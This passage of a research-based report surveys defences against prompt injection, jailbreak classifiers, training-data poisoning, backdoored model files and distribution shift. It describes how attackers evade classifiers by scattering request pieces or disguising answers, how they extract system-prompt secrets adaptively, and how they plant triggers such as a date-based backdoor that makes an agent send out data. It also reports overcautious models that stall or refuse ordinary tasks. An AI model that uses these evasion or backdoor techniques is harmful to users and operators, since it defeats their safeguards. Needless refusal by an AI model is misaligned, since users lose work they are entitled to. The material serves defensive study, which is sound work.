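One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's next and those in fetched material last. Researchers call this an instruction hierarchy. The training examples contain conflicts between sources, and the model learns to give the answer that the higher-ranked source calls for.

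Many tests of injection defences use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and 70 tools in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. Testers plant instructions in the tools' output, then report the attack success rate and the utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. A defence needs good results on both, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

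*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tests a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 4.24% to 0.91% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from about 25% to 32%. A second stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the observed attack success rate to zero but lowered task completion to 28%.

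Training against prompt injection often makes larger models less capable, and *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely reason. Earlier methods consistently train the model not to follow directions in tool outputs and give it few examples where following them is right, even though tool outputs often contain useful directions. In one test, an agent had to change a password and needed a verification code, which it could fetch with its tools. The original model fetched the code and finished the job. A model trained against injection stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to complete the task without help.

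RAISED instead trains the model to behave as if the injection were not there. A frozen copy of the model works through a task with clean tool outputs, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. A second copy then learns to reproduce those probabilities, sometimes from the same clean text and sometimes from a version with an injection added. Training minimises

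L(θ) = average over tasks of Σᵢ D( qᵢ ‖ p_θ( · | h′ᵢ ) )

Here *qᵢ* is the frozen copy's probabilities for the token at position *i*, and *h′ᵢ* is the text before that position, with or without the injection. The second copy has weights θ and gives probabilities *p_θ*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* measures how far apart the two copies' probabilities are and is zero only when they match. Since the legitimate tool output stays in the text, the model can still learn to act on it.

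On the AgentDojo benchmark, RAISED reduced the success rate of attacks against Gemma, an open model from Google, from 39.5% to 1.0%. It lowered utility without attacks by one point. An earlier method, SecAlign++, was as secure but reduced utility by seven points. Dhouib and colleagues considered only static attacks, not adaptive ones.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows the limits of such results by comparing defences on existing and newly generated attacks. On the selected existing cases, no attack succeeded against any configuration, including the one without a defence. On the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against both the undefended agent and SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection. All the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so small differences between defences mean little. But since SecAlign 70B did no better than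 the undefended agent on unfamiliar attacks, it had probably learned to resist only particular kinds of attack.

Recent commercial models resist familiar attacks much better than older models do. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share each task, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models without any outside defence. The attack success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and cite large-scale tests in which adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model. Fable 5's rate is also hard to interpret, because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even with no injection present, perhaps because the test environment looked like an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rate was only 2.1%,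 but it completed just 27.8% of ordinary tasks, and a model that often fails at its user's tasks may fail at the attacker's too.

### Classifiers against jailbreaks

Developers can also use a separate model to check the main model's inputs or outputs for attacks. The best-documented example is Anthropic's system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developers generated training examples from a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the model's output as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which set out to improve the system, reports that the original system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

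The researchers' tests found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them, or have the model answer in disguised language that looked harmless to a classifier that did not see the question. These attacks also make the model less capable, which limits what the attacker gains. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that weaken the model less.

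They first replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To reduce the cost, they added a cheap first stage that checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final system the first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer:

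p = σ( W · ψ + b )

ψ is the list of the model's internal values at the current token. *W* and *b* are numbers learned from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In training, the developers average the score (before σ) over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger a block. In their worked example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate model. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

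Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, then looked for universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions in a subject. Their eight target questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with what they scored as at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

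| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

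The saving in compute is the firmest result. If the first system in the table added 23% to compute, as the original did, the last one adds less than 1%. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. The final system refuses about an eighth as much traffic as the 2025 original, but only about a third less than the rebuilt version in the table's first row. The refusal figures include any real attacks that the system blocked, so the rate of false refusals is lower still.

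The falling rates are weaker evidence of better security than they appear. With only one success, the 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate extends to about 0.028 per 1,000, above the first system's rate. The questions and the rewards for red-teamers also changed between rounds. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions at half the unprotected model's level of detail. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of that system with substantial effort and automated tools. All the researchers work at Anthropic. Their tests covered only these weapons, so the results give little indication of how well classifiers would stop a request for help with fraud.

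### Classifiers against injection

Classifiers have done less well against injection. DeBERTa, a small language model used as a detector, reduced attack success on the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context* from 17.5% to 7.5%, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a similar result for another detector, ProtectAI, which stopped about 93% of attacks on AgentDojo but left utility at about 41%. These detectors probably block much legitimate material because ordinary emails and web pages often contain instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday.

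A more capable detector can avoid some of this loss of utility. PromptArmor, which uses a general language model to find and remove injected text, also had a 7.5% attack success rate in *The Devil is in the Context*, with 90% utility. But Willison argues that even a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. EchoLeak's discoverers did this when they worded their email to look like a normal request to a colleague.

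### Designs that keep untrusted text from deciding actions

Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and limits the harm this can do. In 2023, Willison proposed a design with two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the notes." The privileged model plans to look up the address and send the document. An injection in the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The researchers' own system, CaMeL, deals with this as follows:

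1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where a step requires reading untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts the value needed, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
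4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy allows documents to go only to trusted addresses, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

The main guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that the possible sequences of actions depend only on trusted input. It holds however the attacker words the injection, because the model that makes the plan never receives the injected text.

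On AgentDojo, other research teams have confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it fails most ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* likewise reports 0% attack success and about 30% utility. CaMeL also uses more computing. For the median task, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Yet *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as keeping "comparable task performance".

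Part of the disagreement may come from how testers set up the system. The privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs a description of the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues found these descriptions necessary for reasonable utility, and note that CaMeL's designers had also added them. Results also vary by model. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

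Those tests ran without security policies, so they measured only the performance lost by fixing the plan in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with policies switched on, and it completed 18 of 48 tasks with each of the two models used. Some tasks require sending untrusted values to places that any strict policy would forbid. The paper also presents Randori, a system that completed about twice as many tasks, partly because a program can explicitly approve certain untrusted values, which weakens security somewhat.

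The guarantee also has gaps:

- **Choosing between planned actions.** An attacker cannot add an action, but may influence which planned action the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their plans needed about 40 branches each, against about four on AgentDojo, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A fake button in an advertisement could still lead the agent to a malicious site.
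- **Several agents working together.** Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. An instruction planted in a database passed through the first two as untrusted data. The second agent then included it in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. They fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, after which none of their attacks succeeded.
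- **Mistakes in the rules.** *The Same Zero* (2026) tests a gate that checks where an agent's actions are directed. It let through only three of 576 attacks, all of them password changes. Its rules also checked a field called "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool has one called "recipients", so the gate would not have checked where an email was going.

*The Same Zero* also shows why a 0% attack success rate needs an explanation. One of AgentDojo's built-in defences, which restricts the agent's tools, stopped all 576 attacks but cut utility from 86.6% to 25.0%. Even if all 629 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.5%. CaMeL's 0% is more convincing than a detector's would be because CaMeL's design also gives a reason to expect that result, though only for the attacks that the design rules out.

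### Nine defences and 20,000 attacks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine configurations using an attacker that learned from its failures. The target was an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three secrets, such as an access code, in its system prompt. A second copy of the model tried to extract them by writing ten attacks per round, scoring the replies, and rewriting the most successful attacks for the next round. It made more than 20,000 attempts in total.

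Only the two configurations with an output filter held. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. One configuration used the filter alone and the other combined it with every other defence. Neither leaked anything in 15,000 attacks. Each of the other single defences eventually gave up almost everything:

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
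|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Stating in the prompt that the developer's instructions rank first | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules after the user's text | 277 |

These defences mostly leaked only fragments before failing suddenly, so a short test would have made them look safe. Combining all of them without the output filter worked much better than any one alone. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something and none got a secret. The configuration with no defence failed within ten rounds. With their normal safety settings but no added defence, GPT-5.4 also leaked all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so over 300 rounds.

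The study used a narrow task in which the attacker was the user and each attack was a single message. The full comparison used one model with its safety filters off. A sentence in the prompt set the instruction ranking, so the result does not apply directly to models that developers have trained to rank instructions. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

The biggest limitation is that the filter and the scoring used nearly the same test. The filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt, and the researchers counted a leak only when a reply contained such text. As Deep and colleagues acknowledge, a reply that gave a secret in code could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The result of zero leaks therefore shows that a filter can reliably block exact copies of known text. An email assistant needs a different defence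 because it has to show private data to its user and cannot have a list of everything it must never reveal. EchoLeak got past Copilot's link filter, which also checked outputs.

### Containing injection or preventing it by design

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says prompt injection will remain a "residual risk" that no product can remove, and advises designers to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

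OpenAI takes a similar view of its own products. In a statement about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, the company said that injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI uses its access to the model's weights to run automated attacks against Atlas, aiming to find new methods before outsiders do and release fixes quickly. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deception. If so, searching for suspicious wording will become less useful.

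Supporters of design-level protection think better results are possible. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier wrote that CaMeL "seems like an important advance" and quoted a description of it as treating language models as fundamentally untrusted components. Willison described it as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees and did not just add more AI.

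The NCSC argues that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and CaMeL's design assumes the same. The CaMeL paper also says that injection is not fully solved, because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything.

Researchers still disagree about how much useful work an agent can do if untrusted text never determines its actions. An agent that pays invoices from known suppliers can plan its steps in advance, but one told to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" has to read the emails to find out what needs doing. Better models should make planning in advance less of a disadvantage, as the results on AssetOpsBench suggest, but they will not solve the problem of tasks that depend on untrusted text. For such tasks, operators still have to limit the damage by giving the agent fewer tools and less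 data, isolating it from other systems, and requiring a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo.

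## Corrupted training data and model files

Unlike prompt injection, data poisoning changes the model's weights, so its effects persist and can reach everyone who uses the model. An attacker may also alter the weights directly or hide malicious code in the file that contains them.

### How planted text changes a model

Training adjusts the weights to fit planted text just as it would any other text. The effect depends on whether the attacker wants to make the model worse in general or add one hidden behaviour.

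To make a model worse in general, an attacker plants material that conflicts with the clean data, such as random text or wrong labels. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage by training language models in pairs, one on clean text and one with a share ε of its text corrupted. They compared each pair by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. The damage roughly followed

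P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · εᵃ

Here the two *P*s are the models' perplexities on clean text, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent *a* should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly as the poison increases, so a tenth of the poison would do about a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Their proposed explanation allows exponents below 2, in which case small shares of poison do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. Diluting the poison with clean data still reduces the damage for any positive exponent.

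To install a backdoor, an attacker adds documents to the training data that pair a trigger, such as a rare string of characters, with the behaviour they want. The trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so diluting these documents with more clean text may do little to undo the pairing.

Attackers can also plant false claims that a model may repeat without any trigger. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread harmful medical errors.

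### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

A test can reveal a backdoor only if one of its questions contains the trigger or something close to it. If the trigger is a string of ten letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so a test with a few thousand questions will almost certainly miss it. The test score therefore stays high whether or not there is a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested models with a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's program. At their largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never produced the planted command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger.

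Reading an agent's answers may not reveal a backdoor even when its trigger is present. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned so that, when the system date is in 2026, it makes one extra tool call that sends data to an outsider. The user sees the same answer whether or not the agent makes that call. Someone who tested the agent only with earlier dates would probably have found nothing wrong.

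### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) published the largest test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team chose a harmless target behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens.

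They trained models of four sizes from scratch on 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, and they ran each three times with different random choices, producing 72 models.

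To measure the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the generated text. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded. The table shows approximate final values for 250 poisoned documents, taken from a chart that Anthropic published.

| Weights | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity with the trigger |
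|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or about one training token in 29,000 for the smallest model and one in 620,000 for the largest. All four sizes acquired the backdoor with 250 documents, and none did with 100. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text support the same conclusion, because the gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the models had seen.

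An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents is more alarming than one that needs a fixed percentage of the dataset, because the attacker's work does not grow with the dataset. If an attack needed 0.1% of the tokens, it would take about 155,000 documents of this length to poison the largest model here and about 6.5 million to poison a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, but one person could write 250. Larger datasets also draw on more of the web, which gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

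Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned examples in larger datasets.

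### Larger models, harmful behaviour and later training

The largest model in the October 2025 experiment was small by commercial standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger ones. Souly and colleagues planted harmless backdoors in pre-training and did not test whether they would survive realistic safety training. Another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with more training on clean text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

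Hu and colleagues combined a harmful behaviour with realistic later training in one test. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to teach each model to follow instructions, prefer safer answers and complete command-line tasks as an agent. The ordinary trigger, one of two they tried, was any folder path containing a certain company's name, so that company's own staff would set it off unknowingly. The rare trigger was an odd string that an attacker would have to put in something the agent reads.

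| Weights | Attack success, ordinary trigger | Attack success, rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count a request as a success if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries, so the chance on any single try is lower. The rates in the table come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some system worked. When the poisoned documents instead imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the top rate fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

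A share of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 of the documents that Hu and colleagues used, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment. A similar amount of poison was thus much less effective, but the two experiments differed in both the behaviour and the later training, so it is unclear which difference made the attack harder.

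*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that, when the poison had no trigger, clean fine-tuning removed more of its effect from larger models. The planted text favoured one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points at both the smallest size (65 million weights) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that effect and the largest kept less than 15%.

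Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions, which can overwrite a general preference, but no examples that teach the model to resist the trigger. Both teams trained models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

The fixed-number rule also has exceptions in fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tests a backdoor that makes a model answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this behavior from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. But with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, it showed the behavior at most 4% of the time. Clean data can therefore strengthen a backdoor, though too much of it can weaken one when poisoned examples are scarce, apparently because many training batches then contain no poisoned examples.

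### How attackers can get text into a dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could do so. It covers ten datasets of image addresses, usually with captions, and calculates what an attacker would pay to buy expired domains and replace the images on them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images in one of these datasets, LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the total. When the researchers altered 1,000 images in their own copy, a model trained on it misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

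Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. They logged the requests and returned an error instead of a picture. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none.

Their second attack targeted Wikipedia. Moderators usually remove vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic copies of the site. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could have edited a page just before it was copied. The edit would have stayed in the copy after moderators removed it from the live site.

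After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended integrity checks. The publisher supplies a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the downloader checks that the received file produces the same hash. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper still lacked these hashes.

Researchers have since studied ways to plant text without buying domains. Graf and colleagues used saved web pages to study public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take attempts on about 190,000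 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools. They did not post on live sites, where spam protection could make the attack harder. Advertisements proved a poor way to plant text because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers collect.

Some people now poison data openly, as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes campaigns to fill the web with misleading material, and artists who use the tool Nightshade to make their pictures harder for AI systems to learn from. Propagandists have also tried to poison data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research on Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites that tried to get AI models to repeat its claims, and reports that popular chatbots cite associated sites. These citations do not show that anyone poisoned the chatbots'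 training data, since a chatbot with a search tool can cite a page it never trained on.

### Malicious files, packages and weights

A company that downloads a finished model also depends on whoever made and distributed the files. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes between tampering with a model's code and tampering with its weights. Some file formats can contain code as well as numbers, so loading the model may run an attacker's program. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, avoid this. Ordinary malware scanners can also find many malicious files.

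The software used to run a model can be malicious even if the model is sound. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's preview version in the usual way received the attacker's package instead. It sent out data from their computers, including private login keys.

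Altered weights are harder to detect because they contain no malicious code. Researchers have released models with known backdoors for others to study, including a version of Llama 2 that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a certain word. A malware scanner would find nothing to flag in this model, because the backdoor is stored as ordinary numbers in a file that contains billions of them.

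### What each defence can establish

**Provenance** records list each document's source and collection date. Developers can use them to give less weight to sites where anyone can post, as Graf and colleagues suggest, or to identify which models were trained on a source that later proves to be poisoned. But a record that a page came from a reputable site does not show whether someone had edited the page.

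**Filtering** removes documents that look suspicious, but it has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter stops 99%, an attacker can plant 25,000 and 250 will get through. Random gibberish is fairly easy to detect, but the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiment was ordinary prose. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

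With **cryptographic signing**, a publisher calculates a file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key released exactly this file, but the model may still contain a backdoor if the publisher unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. The check also helps only if people run it. Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all third-party tools for downloading two face datasets ignored the hashes supplied with the data.

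**Backdoor detection** looks for signs of a trigger in the finished model. Microsoft's scanner works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers that structure a chat, which tends to make a backdoored model repeat parts of its poisoned training data.
2. It picks out short strings from that text as possible triggers.
3. It ranks them by how strongly they show three effects. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes its output much less varied, and often still works when part of it is missing.

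Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. The scanner needs a model's weights, so customers who can only use a model through a company's servers cannot scan it. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

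Other methods may produce only a clue to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies one such method to the backdoored Llama 2 model. The method's top-ranked strings were related in meaning to the real trigger, but none set off the backdoor, so an investigator would still have had to find the exact wording.

None of these checks can guarantee that a model's weights are clean, so Hu and colleagues also recommend limiting what an agent can do, as operators do against prompt injection. These limits can work even if the operator doesn't know the trigger, because they apply when the agent attempts a harmful action. They offer less protection when the harm is in the work itself, such as a subtle security flaw in code the operator requested.

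## Unusual conditions and fallback plans

AI systems also fail when nobody is attacking them, usually because of distribution shift between training and use. The inputs, the frequency of each outcome, or the relation between inputs and outcomes may change. These changes need different remedies, and some are much harder to notice than others.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays of adults under 60, then uses it on a ward where most patients are over 80. The model now receives many X-rays of a kind that was rare in training, so the distribution of inputs P(*x*) has changed, but the chance of each diagnosis *y* for a given X-ray *x*, P(*y*|*x*), has not. Accuracy falls only if the model learned little about X-rays of that kind, and training on more X-rays from older patients should help.

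The frequencies can change while the disease itself looks the same. Imagine a flu alarm that catches 80% of flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In winter, when 200 of every 1,000 patients have flu, it flags 160 of them and 80 others, so two-thirds of its alarms are right. In summer, when only 20 in 1,000 have flu, it flags 16 of them and 98 others, and 14% of its alarms are right. If the hospital knows the new frequency, it can correct the model's probabilities without retraining:

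new odds = old odds × (new odds of the disease ÷ old odds of the disease)

An alarm that is right two-thirds of the time in winter has odds of 2 to 1 of being right. The odds that a patient has flu fall from 0.25 in winter to about 0.020 in summer, or about 0.08 times their winter value. Multiplying the alarm's winter odds by 0.08 gives summer odds of about 0.16 to 1, a probability of about 14%, which matches the count.

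A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to deal with than a change in the inputs themselves. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict from admission records which patients are likely to die. If a better treatment comes into use, patients whose records once indicated high risk will mostly survive. The records look the same as before, so comparing new ones with old ones won't reveal the change. The hospital finds out only when it compares predictions with outcomes, and it then has to retrain the model on recent patients.

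### Tests with damaged and unfamiliar data

Researchers first measured these losses on a large scale with pictures. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on pictures with ordinary damage rather than the worst change an attacker could find. They compared AlexNet, an early neural network, with the later and more accurate ResNet designs, and found that relative robustness, or how much performance drops from clean pictures to damaged ones, had barely changed. This suggests that improving performance on clean pictures had done little to reduce that drop.

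ImageNet-C covers only some kinds of image damage. According to *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), it includes three kinds of noise and four of blur but leaves out rotated, shifted and partly hidden objects. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of changes in data that occur in real use, which artificial damage may not resemble.

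Robustness to one kind of change only partly carries over to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial examples gave substantial protection against common changes, even though attackers had already broken it. But *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* cites work arguing that resistance to small adversarial changes is unrelated to resistance to rotations and shifts, though it criticises that work for comparing only a few kinds of change. An operator who expects rain on the camera lens should therefore test with rain, because a system that handles blur well may not handle rain well.

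### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals have long experience of distribution shift with the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program built into electronic patient records. It warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Researchers usually judge such models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

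When outside researchers tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic then developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems. This looks like a clear improvement, though the two ranges come from different studies. Performance still varied a great deal between institutions.

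The second version also produced many alerts, most of which were false (a low positive predictive value). As in the summer flu example, a model with a high AUC can rank patients well and still give mostly false alarms when few of them have the disease. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

Some of the variation may come from how researchers measured performance. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, explains that the share of patients with sepsis and the definition of a case both strongly affect the results. Patient populations, medical practice and the quality of records also differ between hospitals. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally. The study of the second version recommends that each hospital do this testing, because a published average doesn't show which differences will matter there.

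### Confidence scores and deferral

A system that recognises its doubtful cases can pass them to a person. Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest one serves as a confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right:

P(answer is right | confidence = *c*) = *c*, for every value of *c*

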